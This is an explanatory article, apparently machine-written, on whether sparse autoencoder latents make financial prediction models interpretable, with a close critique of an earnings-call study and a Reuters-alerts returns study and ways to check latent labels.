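# Do sparse autoencoder latents make a financial prediction model interpretable, and how can a latent's label be checked?

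## What a latent is and how a prediction model uses it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, and its value on a piece of text is its activation. A latent "fires" when its activation is above zero. Many latents fire on passages that have something in common, so a person or a language model can give them short labels, such as "legal terms about contracts". Researchers first built SAEs to study language models. Since 2025, some have also fed latents to classifiers that forecast stock returns or earnings surprises (reported earnings per share minus the analysts' consensus, scaled by the spread of their forecasts). They offer the labels as an explanation of what the classifier has learned.

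Suppose such a classifier takes the transcript of a firm's quarterly earnings call and predicts that next quarter's earnings will fall short of the forecast. The prediction comes with a list of labels: "expressions of uncertainty", "supply shortages", "contract disputes". The list resembles the reasons an analyst might give, but it explains the prediction only if latents of this kind do precede bad quarters, these particular latents influenced this prediction, and the labels match what the latents respond to in this transcript. The list is worth including only if it also helps someone who reads it.

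### The internal vector and its latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through its layers. This running vector, called the residual stream, has 3,584 coordinates in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* that a model must represent many more concepts than it has coordinates, so each concept spreads over many coordinates and each coordinate contributes to several concepts. Reading the vector one coordinate at a time therefore does not work. Packing concepts this way is usually called superposition, and the packed vector is called the dense representation. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of financial uses, Barclays analysts Tatsat and Shater (2025) explain superposition and use the usual term "polysemantic" for a unit that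 responds to several unrelated things.

An SAE gives the concepts more room. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as two functions. The encoder turns the internal vector $x$ into a much longer vector of latents $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the model's original space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's activation and adds up the results. Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latent" to distinguish these learned directions from the concepts the model is thought to use. Many papers use "feature" for both.

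To train an SAE, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, leave the model's own weights alone, collect the vectors at one layer, and adjust the SAE until it makes this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the latents that fire and charges $\lambda$ for each. (Older SAEs, and the version that Tatsat and Shater describe, charge for the sum of the activations instead of the count.)

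In a toy example, a model has two coordinates and its SAE has three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) standing for layoffs, debt and a lowered forecast. The first coordinate rises with talk of layoffs or of a lowered forecast, so its value alone doesn't identify either one. The internal vector at one token is (3.2, 4.1). The encoder in this example uses the same directions as weights and has no bias, so it takes the dot product of the vector with each direction and gets 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. If all three latents fired at those values, the decoder would return (6.32, 8.26), about twice the original vector.

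The function $\sigma$ has to set the unneeded latents to zero. JumpReLU does this to any latent whose value is below a threshold learned for that latent, and leaves the others unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 4.5, or with K = 1, only the third latent fires, at 5.2, and the decoder returns (3.12, 4.16). This misses the original by (0.08, −0.06), a squared error of 0.01. With a penalty of $\lambda$ = 0.1 for each firing latent, the loss is 0.11. The layoffs and debt latents together would rebuild the vector perfectly, but the loss would be 0.20 because two latents would fire.

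Some error therefore remains by design, because a small inaccuracy adds less to the loss than another latent would. In the toy case, if the speaker had mentioned layoffs and debt together, this SAE would still register a lowered forecast, because that code gives a lower loss. Nothing in the loss refers to layoffs, debt or earnings. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat recovery of the true underlying structure as separate from a low loss. Researchers using synthetic data can compare the latents with the structure that generated it, but in a language model they don't know the true structure and must test each interpretation.

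### Gemma Scope

Training SAEs on a large model takes a lot of computation, and most financial researchers do not attempt it. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 took to create Gemma Scope, a free collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, with between about 16,000 and a million latents in each SAE. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The earnings-call study, *SAE-FiRE* (Zhang, Liu and Du, 2025), uses two SAEs from this collection. Chen and colleagues use one with 131,072 latents, about 37 times the number of coordinates (3,584).

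None of these SAEs was made for finance. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text similar to the general text Google used to train the first Gemma. Chen and colleagues looked for latents that respond to any of 46 economic topics and kept 7,278 of the 131,072, or 5.6%.

Reconstruction quality also depends on the text. Of the collections Lieberum and colleagues tested, the SAEs did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The tests used passages of 1,024 tokens, and the error at the residual stream grew with position in the passage before levelling off. Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts of up to 20,000 tokens, so one would have to test an SAE on earnings calls to know how well it reconstructs the model's state two hours in.

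### From tokens to a document

An SAE produces one set of latent activations per token, but an earnings surprise belongs to a whole call. Pooling therefore combines each latent's activations across the call's transcript into one value, usually the sum, the mean or the maximum.

Summing a latent's activations over a transcript can rank latents differently than taking their maximum. Suppose that in a transcript of 10,000 tokens, one latent fires at 0.5 on 40 tokens and another fires once, at 8. The first ranks higher by sum, 20 to 8, but lower by maximum, 0.5 to 8.

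Papers differ in how they combine a latent's activations across the tokens of a document. Zhang and colleagues sum them. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the maximum when they plot a latent against a model's predictions, and count a document as activating the latent if any token does. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses both the mean and the maximum, and *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps only the strongest few latents at each token before summing. *Latent Terms* (2026) offers a little evidence for the sum. In its document-search experiments the maximum did slightly but consistently worse, which the paper attributes to the loss of repeated weak activations, but this result may not carry over to return prediction. Chen and colleagues do not state how they pool the tokens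 of a news alert, though the choice probably matters less for alerts that average 86 characters than for a call of 8,500 words.

Summing a latent's activations across a document can make its label misleading in two ways. The sum grows with the document's length, so it can partly reflect how long the executives talked. Also, people usually write labels from the passages where a latent activates most strongly, but a sum over thousands of tokens may consist mainly of weak activations elsewhere. A label that is accurate for those passages could therefore misdescribe the sum the classifier receives.

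### Latents as inputs, or an SAE attached to a finished model

Papers on "interpretable" prediction with SAEs use two different arrangements, sometimes under one title.

In one of them, latents are the inputs of a new classifier. A language model processes the text, the SAE converts its vectors into latents, pooling yields one value $s_j$ for latent $j$, and a logistic regression learns a weight $w_j$ for it. The log-odds of the prediction are

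$$b + \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Zhang and colleagues predict earnings surprises this way, and Chen and colleagues predict stock returns from Reuters alerts. The regression makes the forecast, not the language model. It doesn't use any information the SAE failed to reconstruct, which may reduce accuracy, but every input to the prediction appears in the regression's sum. An explanation built on these latents therefore explains the regression. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the success of latents in a classifier does not establish what the original language model computes.

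In the other arrangement, the prediction model already exists, and researchers attach an SAE to inspect it. Kerrigan and colleagues began with a finished classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business and science or technology. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents on the classifier's 768-coordinate vectors, and exactly 8 of those latents fire at each token. Chen and colleagues did something similar elsewhere in their paper. They asked Gemma whether a *Wall Street Journal* article would raise or lower a quantity such as real GDP, then traced the answer back to latents.

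The internal vector is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, and the later layers receive both. In the toy case, the error (0.08, −0.06) would pass through the model without a label and could influence the output. Lieberum and colleagues measure the effect of leaving out the error by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ and recording how much worse the language model then predicts the next token. Predictions consistently worsen more when the replacement is made at the residual stream than at the other two places in each layer where they trained SAEs. They conjecture that this is because all later layers depend on that stream. The financial studies also take their latents from the residual stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes mathematically guaranteed bounds on the mismatch and finds that the certified gap for Gemma SAEs widens with depth, although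 the paper attributes some looseness in the bounds to the abrupt jump in JumpReLU.

Chen and colleagues report that corporate finance accounts for 61% of the total contribution behind Gemma's forecasts of business investment. That total covers only the 7,278 latents with economic labels. It excludes the other 123,794 latents and the error $e$, so the 61% is a share of the labelled latents' contribution. How much the labelled latents contribute to the whole decision is a separate figure.

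The error also complicates experiments. A researcher who changes a latent from $f$ to $f'$ and hands the model the new reconstruction has made two changes at once, since the old remainder has disappeared as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the remedy, which is to add only the difference to the original vector:

$$x' = x + W_{dec}(f' - f)$$

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The list of labels beside the earnings prediction carries four claims.

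1. The latent predicts the outcome: on documents that played no part in training, its activation is statistically related to the surprise or the return.
2. The latent drives this model's decision: removing or changing it alters the output.
3. The label is accurate on these documents.
4. Knowing the label helps someone.

A latent can be predictive but have little effect on a model's decisions. Suppose two latents activate on the same passages about supply shortages. Both predict earnings, but a regression that includes one gains little from the other and may give it a weight near zero. The same distinction applies to a finished model. Kerrigan and colleagues rank latents by the share of activating documents that receive a given verdict, and a latent for sports statistics scores highly for "sports". This shows that the latent and the verdict occur together, but not whether the verdict would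 change without the latent. Conversely, a latent can drive a model's decisions without being predictive, as when an overfitted regression gives a large weight to a latent that has no relation to earnings outside the training years.

Accurate predictions are not evidence that the latents' labels are correct, because a logistic regression uses only the activations. Someone could shuffle the labels at random among the latents without changing the classifier's accuracy. Evidence for a label has to come from text, preferably the kind of text the classifier is used on. A latent labeled "legal terms" based on web pages might fire in earnings calls mostly on the disclaimer about forward-looking statements near the beginning, which would make it a poor sign of a contract dispute. Kerrigan and colleagues warn that words outside a snippet can influence a latent's activations on it, so someone who tests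 the snippet without the rest of the article may get different values.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence similarly. They count a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected passages that activate the latent, and as better supported if it predicts where the latent will and will not fire on unseen text. A correlation in the training data is weak evidence that a latent is predictive, and firing alongside a behaviour is weak evidence that the latent helps produce it.

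The fourth claim is that labels help people, and it can be false even when the first three are true. A latent labelled "numerical values" might predict surprises, affect the classifier's output and have an accurate label, but an analyst who learned this would still not know whether to trust the forecast for a particular firm. Testing whether labels help requires giving them to some people but not others and comparing how well the two groups do.

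## The earnings-call study that asked whether its latents are interpretable

Zhang and colleagues built SAE-FiRE to predict from an earnings call transcript whether a firm's earnings surprise is positive or negative. They looked up the labels of the latents their method ranked highest, and they argue that these latents make the classifier more interpretable as well as more accurate.

The paper has several versions, and all the results below come from the 2025 text, whose experiments use earnings calls. A revised abstract also mentions regulatory filings and financial news and claims results on three datasets. The version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, with two more authors, describes only earnings calls.

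### From 9,324 calls to a prediction

The sample is 9,324 calls held between 2012 and 2014 by large US firms with market values above $1 billion and daily trading above $50 million. The transcripts come from the investment website Seeking Alpha, and the reported and forecast earnings come from IBES, a database of analysts' estimates. Zhang and colleagues dropped calls with a surprise smaller than 0.5 in either direction, meaning less than half the spread of the analysts' forecasts. This leaves two well-separated classes, but nobody can apply this filter in advance because it depends on the outcome. The classifier would probably do worse if tested on all calls.

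The inputs to the prediction are Gemma 2 latents, each summed over the whole call. The smaller set-up uses layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The larger one uses layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model and an SAE with about 131,000.

That is far more inputs than there are calls, so the next step ranks the latents and keeps the best. Zhang and colleagues tried two rankings. The F-test takes one latent at a time and compares the gap between the two classes with the variation inside them:

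$$F_j = \frac{n_+(m_+ - m)^2 + n_-(m_- - m)^2}{s^2}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the latent's average sums in the $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative calls, $m$ is its average over all calls, and $s^2$ is the variance within the classes. The other ranking fits decision trees to the outcomes and scores each latent by the improvement from splitting on it, so it can identify latents that are useful only in combination with others. The tree-based ranking gave better results in both set-ups, with the top 1,500 latents of the smaller SAE and the top 4,500 of the larger.

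A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights then makes the prediction. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that take the language model's own internal vector as input. One is a logistic regression and the other is a small neural network.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | AUC | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state, logistic regression | 0.761 | 0.628 | 0.737 |
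| Last hidden state, neural network | 0.770 | 0.634 | 0.731 |
| All latents of the 2B model, boosted trees | – | 0.621 | – |
| All latents of the 2B model, neural network | – | 0.642 | – |
| Top 1,500 latents, 2B model, layer 5 | 0.789 | 0.632 | 0.735 |
| Top 1,500 latents, 2B model, layer 12 | 0.793 | 0.657 | 0.743 |
| Top 1,500 latents, 2B model, layer 20 | 0.788 | 0.635 | 0.740 |
| Top 4,500 latents, 9B model, layer 20 | 0.801 | 0.668 | 0.757 |

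AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive call above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.657 means the classifier ranks the pair correctly about two times in three. F1 is calculated for each class and combines the share of the class's members that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Weighted F1 averages the two classes' scores, weighted by class size.

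### How good the predictions are

Accuracy is a weak measure here because a classifier can score well by always answering "positive", since firms beat the analysts' consensus more often than they miss it. If a fifth of the test calls are negative, such a classifier would be right 80% of the time, about as often as the two versions of SAE-FiRE, which reach 79.3% and 80.1%.

Weighted F1 does distinguish them from a constant answer, which would score 0.711 under the same assumption. The smaller version's accuracy and F1 are consistent with a classifier that catches about 34 of 278 negative calls and wrongly flags about 43 positive ones, though these counts are a rough reconstruction from two averages, not figures from the paper. A call flagged by such a classifier would be negative a little under half the time, well above the base rate, but the classifier would miss nearly nine in ten negative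 calls.

The AUC doesn't depend on where one draws the line between positive and negative, so it is the better measure. It does have a sampling error. For an AUC of $A$ on $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative cases, a common approximation is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_0-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

The test set holds 1,389 calls. With a fifth of them negative, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.017 for the AUC of 0.657. This calculation, too, is not from the paper. The AUC is about nine standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the selected latents together almost certainly carry information about the surprise.

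Their lead over the dense representation is less certain. They score 0.657 against the better probe's 0.634, and the gap of 0.023 is not much more than one standard error. Both classifiers ranked the same calls, so they share some of their error, and a paired test might still find a real difference. The abstract calls the improvement significant, but the results tables give one number per method and no standard errors.

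Trying many settings can also make a method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs for the smaller SAE and seven for the larger, each with two rankings, and highlight the best result. They used validation data to tune settings such as the regression's penalty, but if they chose the cut-off by its score on the test calls, some of the lead is due to luck.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a comparison of SAE latents with ordinary probes on many datasets. On some very noisy datasets, the latents seemed to do better when the researchers took the highest test score. When they instead had to choose between the two methods using validation data, they could not reliably pick the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance. Earnings surprises are also noisy, so the same could happen with them.

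### Pooling, layer and model size

Even a secure lead would not show that the SAE produced it, because the probes and SAE-FiRE differ in several other ways.

SAE-FiRE and the probes differ most in how much of the call they receive. SAE-FiRE adds up latents from every token, while the probes get only the final token's vector. That vector can draw on everything said earlier, but Gemma's training shapes it to predict the next token, not to summarise the call. Earnings calls also end with very little useful information. In a Boston Scientific transcript that Zhang and colleagues reprint, the operator reads out the dial-in numbers for the replay, thanks the participants and tells them they may disconnect.

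A fairer baseline would also pool the dense vectors over the whole call. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that this would matter. Its authors found combining latents over many tokens "really promising", but much of the gain disappeared once they built an attention probe, which works on the dense vectors and learns how much weight to give each token. They did not test earnings calls, so the size of the effect in SAE-FiRE is unknown.

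The probes and the best latents probably use different layers too. "Last hidden state" normally means the output of a model's top layer, whereas the best latents come from layer 12. When Zhang and colleagues took latents from layer 20 of the same model, the AUC fell to 0.635, level with the better probe. They suggest that the middle layer does better because it balances details of wording against more abstract meaning. If so, a dense vector from layer 12 might have the same advantage.

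Selecting among the latents accounts for more of the lead than the latents themselves. A neural network that received all the latents of the smaller SAE reached 0.642, only 0.008 above the neural network on the dense vector. The other 0.015 appears when the method discards most latents and switches to logistic regression. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result with all latents to overfitting, which is plausible with so few calls. But discarding inputs that look useless is a standard statistical step that one could also apply to a pooled dense vector.

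The probes use the smaller model, which is a further problem for the 0.668 result from the 9-billion-parameter model. The improvement over 0.657 may come from the larger language model, the larger SAE or both.

The sums also grow with the length of the call, and length might predict surprises, for instance if analysts ask more questions when they have doubts. Length would then be a legitimate signal, but none of the labels would describe it. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens, or testing a classifier that receives only the token count, would show how much of the result depends on length.

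The paper attributes some of the method's success to sparsity, because a latent fires in a few relevant places while noise appears everywhere. Few latents do fire on any single token. Neuronpedia, a public website that displays latents and their labels, lists an average of about 80 per token for the smaller SAE (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*). Over a call of 10,000 tokens, that is about 800,000 firings, or about 49 per latent. They won't be spread evenly, but many latents will have a sum above zero in almost any call. Summing therefore removes most of the sparsity, and any record of where in the call a latent fired, before the regression receives its inputs.

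The same entry puts the variance that the SAE's reconstruction explains at 75%, so the regression has to do without the remaining quarter.

### Which calls served as the test

The paper is also unclear about how the models were tested. In one place it describes five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is held out in turn. Elsewhere it describes a test set from a later period, used "to prevent lookahead bias", but still reports metrics averaged over folds.

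Both statements could be true if five models, each trained on a different four-fifths of the earlier calls, were all tested on the same later calls. The size of the test set fits this, since it has 1,389 calls and a fifth of 9,324 would be about 1,865. If the folds mixed the years, a firm's spring call could be in the training data and its summer call in the test set. The classifier could then do well by recognising firms that usually beat their forecasts, since a firm's calls share products, executives and turns of phrase.

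The ranking step raises a similar concern. According to the description of the training process, the latents were selected before cross-validation. If the ranking used the outcomes of calls that later served to evaluate the classifier, some latents were selected because they fit those calls, and the AUC is too high. Ranking the latents again within each training fold avoids this.

One reprinted passage seems to date from 2015, although the sample is supposed to end in 2014. In it, an executive discusses what happened to gas prices in 2014 and refers to April and May of "last year".

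### The labels beside the forecast

To find out what the classifier had captured, Zhang and colleagues looked up the top-ranked latents on Neuronpedia, whose labels a language model wrote from general text. An appendix lists 15 for each model, although one latent of the larger model appears twice. These are some of them:

| Model | Latent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 4334 | legal terms and phrases related to contracts and warranties |
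| 2B | 3820 | financial terms and references to wealth or monetary values |
| 2B | 5096 | references to urban environments and their characteristics |
| 2B | 4961 | references to oil and gas exploration in a geographical context |
| 2B | 2401 | references to awards and achievements |
| 9B | 129720 | conditional phrases and expressions of uncertainty |
| 9B | 24250 | concepts related to economic supply dynamics |
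| 9B | 36381 | topics related to regulations and their impact on the economy |
| 9B | 54667 | specific numerical values or measurements in a scientific context |
| 9B | 114574 | terms related to real estate and urban development |

Zhang and colleagues believe all of the top latents are "relevant to topics in a financial and corporate-earnings discourse". Almost any label would pass this test, because listed companies build cities, run hospitals, drill for oil and take measurements, and their executives discuss all of these on earnings calls. References to urban environments are relevant to a property developer, but that doesn't explain why they would help predict an earnings surprise. The match is informative only if we know how many randomly chosen latents have labels that seem equally relevant, especially since a search through thousands of latents will turn up some by chance.

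Several labels may only identify industries. Besides oil and gas and real estate, the full lists include medical conditions, medical interventions and transport logistics. Suppose energy firms missed their forecasts unusually often in these years. A latent that fires on talk of drilling would then help the classifier, even if nothing the executives said signalled trouble. An analyst who saw "oil and gas exploration" beside a forecast might wrongly conclude that the firm had said something worrying about its exploration. Checking whether the latent still predicts surprises among firms in the same industry would show whether it captures more than the industry itself.

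The lists also cover only a small share of the classifiers' inputs. One includes 15 of the smaller regression's 1,500 inputs (1%), and the other includes 14 distinct latents out of 4,500 (about 0.3%). Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the listed latents contribute to any prediction. If the weight is spread over hundreds of other latents, an analyst could read every label in the table and still know very little about the forecast.

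A high rank also doesn't mean that a latent has a large effect on the prediction. The ranks come from the selection step, before the regression has learned any weights, so two overlapping latents can both rank highly even if the regression then barely uses one of them. Neither ranking has a sign, so "expressions of uncertainty" could count towards a positive or a negative surprise. The regression's signed weights would show which, but the lists omit them. Zhang and colleagues also do not test whether removing any of the listed latents changes the predictions.

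### Passages where the latents fire

The appendix shows a few transcripts in which particular latents fire. Two passages, both from calls with a negative surprise, illustrate latent 24250, labelled "economic supply dynamics". In one, the fertiliser maker CF Industries discusses excess nitrogen capacity and plants shutting down in high-cost regions. In the other, an executive explains that a cold winter drained gas storage and producers responded by pumping more.

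The label fits both passages well, but both also concern commodity prices and mention the price of natural gas in North America. A latent for commodity markets, or even for gas, could activate on the same text. Distinguishing these possibilities would require passages about the supply of something else, such as computer chips or nurses, and passages about gas that don't mention supply. It would also require passages where the latent doesn't activate, to check whether the label wrongly fits them too.

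Two chosen calls are also weak evidence that the latent points to bad news. The "negative" beside each transcript is the actual outcome, but the paper says the model interprets these passages as negative surprises. To support that, Zhang and colleagues would need to show what the classifier predicted for the calls and how the prediction changed without the latent. They also link latent 36381, on regulation, to positive surprises based on two transcripts.

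Their remaining example is latent 16491, whose label, "phrases indicating factual information or definitive assertions", looks doubtful. In the Boston Scientific call, the latent does not fire in one exchange between an analyst and the chief executive but fires often in the next. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such focused latents are reliable indicators of the surprise. Yet in the exchange where it does not fire, the chief executive states that his company had not previously offered a competing product in the United States and that some competitors had recently had problems with theirs. A reader who knew only the label would probably expect the latent to fire there too. Even an accurate label would not make the latent a reliable indicator of earnings.

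The limitations listed by Zhang and colleagues concern prediction. Strict selection may throw away weak signals that would help in combination, a two-way classification ignores the size of the surprise, and running large models on long transcripts takes a lot of computation. They also note that the SAEs were built for general language and suggest that fine-tuning them on financial text could improve the forecasts. Fine-tuning could also change what each latent responds to, so the labels on Neuronpedia might no longer apply and someone would have to write and test new ones.

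## Do labelled latents predict as well as dense representations?

In the earnings-call study, latents predicted slightly better than the dense representation, but the study also gave several reasons to doubt that the SAE produced the improvement. Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on stock returns. They conclude in the November 2026 version of their paper that interpretability brings "a substantial improvement" in prediction.

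### Reuters alerts and the next day's returns

The data are 2.1 million Reuters alerts about US-listed firms from 2015 to 2024, all published between 4 p.m. and 9 a.m., when the market is closed. Gemma 2 9B processes each alert, and the SAE converts the model's internal state into latents. Chen and colleagues keep only the 7,278 latents they had matched to economic topics. At the start of each year, they fit a logistic regression on the previous four years of alerts to predict whether the firm's return over the three days around an alert is positive.

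During the following year, the regression gives every new alert a probability of a positive return. Chen and colleagues average these probabilities for each firm and day, then buy the 20% of firms with the highest averages and sell short the 20% with the lowest. They count only the return from the next session's open to its close. The dense baseline uses the same alerts, regression and trading rule, but its inputs are the coordinates of Gemma's final-layer vector.

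The table gives annualised Sharpe ratios (average excess return divided by volatility) for two versions of the portfolio. One puts the same amount into each firm, and the other weights firms by market value.

| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe, equal weights | Sharpe, value weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense final-layer vector | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| Top 10 latents | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
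| Top 50 | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| Top 100 | 4.15 | 1.76 | 51.33% |
| Top 500 | 4.50 | 1.90 | 51.38% |
| Top 1,000 | 4.45 | 1.92 | 51.33% |
| Top 3,000 | 4.95 | 1.92 | 51.42% |
| Top 5,000 | 4.78 | 1.91 | 51.38% |
| All 7,278 | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

The accuracies are hardly different. Going from the dense vector to all the latents yields about one more correct prediction in every 180. A constant guess might do as well, because returns after these alerts were negative slightly more often than positive. The first year with four earlier years of alerts is 2019, and the yearly figures imply that about 51.4% of alerts from 2019 to 2024 came with a return of zero or less. Someone who always answered "negative" would be right about that often. (The comparison is rough, since the accuracies in the table are daily averages over firms.)

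Accuracy matters little for this strategy, however. The portfolio uses the ranking of firms and ignores the middle 60%, and a tiny edge on each of many firms can produce a high Sharpe ratio because the errors partly cancel. The Sharpe ratio is therefore the figure to compare, and it has a sampling error too. For an annualised Sharpe ratio $S$ estimated from $Y$ years of independent daily returns, a common approximation is

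$$SE(S) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + S^2/504}{Y}}$$

With six test years, this gives a standard error of about 0.41 for every row. The formula and these calculations are not in the paper, whose table has no standard errors. If the two portfolios' returns were independent, the equal-weighted lead of all the latents (1.55) would be about 2.6 standard errors. The portfolios trade on the same news, so their returns are probably correlated, which would make the standard error of the difference smaller and means the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

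The other leads are less certain. With value weights, all the latents together lead the dense vector by 0.44, which is only 1.7 standard errors even if the two portfolios have a correlation of 0.8. Chen and colleagues also say that 50 latents are enough to outperform the dense vector, but with equal weights that lead is 0.17, well within the error if the correlation is again 0.8.

### Where the lead could come from

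The encoder computes each latent from the model's internal vector at one layer, so the latents can't contain information about the news that this vector lacks. If they predict better than a dense vector, either that dense vector is the wrong comparison, or the latents present the same information in a form that suits logistic regression.

Chen and colleagues take the dense vector from Gemma's final layer but the latents from layer 20, near the middle. In the earnings-call study, changing the layer was enough to erase the latents' lead, and it could matter as much here. The table is missing a regression on the dense vector from layer 20. Running it would take almost no extra compute, because computing the latents already requires that vector.

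Latents could also improve prediction because of their form, even if they had no meaning. A logistic regression on the dense vector can only use a weighted sum of the coordinates. Latents have thresholds, so a regression on them can respond to very bad news and ignore mildly bad news. It also has twice as many weights to fit. But 7,278 random directions with thresholds would offer the same flexibility, so if they predicted returns equally well, the improvement would not depend on the latents representing economic concepts.

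Chen and colleagues write that selecting the economically relevant latents improves prediction as well as making the representation interpretable. They selected latents using generated phrases about each topic, without looking at returns, so the selection can't have leaked information about returns. But the table compares the selected latents only with the dense vector. Showing that the selection helps would require comparing them with the SAE's full set of latents, or with 7,278 others that fire about as often. Latents for cookery would presumably predict poorly, but latents for negation, comparison or large numbers might predict well, and none of these is among the 46 topics.

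Picking the best of many test scores can also make latents look better than they are, as it did in the sparse-probing experiments mentioned earlier. This is less of a problem in the returns test, because the full set of latents is the obvious one to try and performance mostly rises with the number of latents. The comparison is still uneven, because eight sets of latents are compared with only one dense vector from one layer.

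### Later data, trading costs and memory

Unlike the full set, the smaller sets are flawed because they are chosen partly using returns from the test period. Chen and colleagues rank all 7,278 latents by the absolute size of their weights, averaged over every training window, and use the same top 10 or 50 in each test year. The list for 2019 therefore depends partly on returns from 2019 to 2023. If the test years run from 2019 to 2024, four of the six training windows contain 2019, and only the 2024 test uses a list based entirely on earlier data.

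The paper re-estimates the weights from past data each year, so later returns affect only which latents enter the regression. With more than two million alerts, the ranking may be stable enough for this to matter little. But the paper keeps only 10 of 7,278 latents, and using later returns to choose inputs helps most when few are kept. Ranking the latents within each training window, as the main text describes, would remove this doubt, but according to a footnote the paper uses a single list.

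The test deducts no trading costs, although the strategy opens and closes both sides of the portfolio every day. If its volatility is 10% a year, the level to which Chen and colleagues scale their portfolios in another test, a Sharpe ratio of 5.22 means a return of about 52% a year, or 0.21% a day. The strategy makes four trades a day, buying and selling the long side and selling and buying back the short side, so a cost of about 0.05% per trade would eliminate the whole return.

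Such costs would also apply to the dense baseline, since it trades equally often. They matter more for interpreting the size of the lead, which is 1.55 when every firm counts equally and 0.44 when large firms count for more. The difference suggests that much of the lead comes from smaller firms, whose shares usually cost more to trade.

Gemma may also have learned about the test period from its training text. Google released Gemma 2 in mid-2024, close to the end of the test, so that text could include accounts of what happened to these firms after the alerts. Chen and colleagues reply that any contamination is common to both representations, and cite evidence that small models are less likely to memorise individual firms' daily returns. This supports the comparison more than the Sharpe ratios, which shared contamination could still inflate. Even the comparison is fair only if a regression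 can extract memorised information equally well from the middle and final layers. Testing on alerts published after Gemma's training data ends would resolve both problems.

### Reading 7,278 inputs, or ten

Even if the lead is real and every label is right, the regression with all the latents is still hard to understand, partly because its labels are so coarse. The 7,278 latents share 46 topics, an average of 158 latents per topic. One latent labelled "Leverage" may count towards a positive return and another towards a negative one. An analyst who sees both labels learns only that the alert had something to do with debt, which was probably already clear from the alert.

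Sparsity helps somewhat, because an explanation of one forecast can leave out the inactive latents. The explanation may still be too long to read, and shortening it can mislead. In a made-up example, an alert activates 60 of the labelled latents. The ten with the largest contributions each raise the log-odds of a gain, by 0.30 in total. The other fifty lower it by 0.008 each, or 0.40 in total. If the constant is zero, the log-odds are -0.10 and the forecast is negative, but a list of the top ten latents would show only reasons to expect a gain.

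The better Sharpe ratio does not make up for any of this either. A regression on the dense vector is already a weighted sum of inputs, but those inputs have no names. Using the latents gives each input a name but doubles the number of terms.

With only ten latents, someone could work out by hand what the model would predict for an alert, and notice if a weight had an implausible sign. This version's equal-weighted Sharpe ratio is 3.44, against 3.67 for the dense vector, and its value-weighted ratio is slightly higher than the dense vector's. If that holds up when the ranking uses only past data, a model small enough to read would predict returns about as well as the dense baseline. That would be a more useful finding than the 5.22 for all the latents, because nobody can read that model in this way. Going from all the latents to ten lowers the Sharpe ratio by a third, so making the model readable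 does reduce performance, though the comparison with the dense vector doesn't show this.

The ten latents still need accurate labels, and their current labels are odd. Four are about macroeconomics (unemployment and GDP), four are about financial markets (commodities, derivatives and fixed income), and the other two are about financial distress and revenue growth. Chen and colleagues think this is because a few broad signals apply to many firms, while corporate news is more varied and so spreads over many latents. Corporate finance does become the largest theme once the list reaches about 1,000 latents.

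But the portfolio ranks firms against one another on the same day, so a signal that affects all of them alike can't improve it. And a short alert about a single company rarely discusses GDP. Perhaps the "GDP" latents fire when anything grows or shrinks, and the "unemployment" latents fire when a company announces cuts. None of the 46 topics is for good or bad news as such, so if the set included a latent for the tone of an alert, it would be labelled with some economic topic.

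The tone of these alerts predicts returns well on its own. Chen and colleagues asked Gemma whether each alert was positive or negative for the firm, and trading on the answers gave a Sharpe ratio of 4.24. That portfolio included every classified firm, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. Reading a few hundred alerts on which the ten latents fire, and a few hundred on which they don't, would show whether the labels or the tone better describes the latents.

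### Latents from price charts

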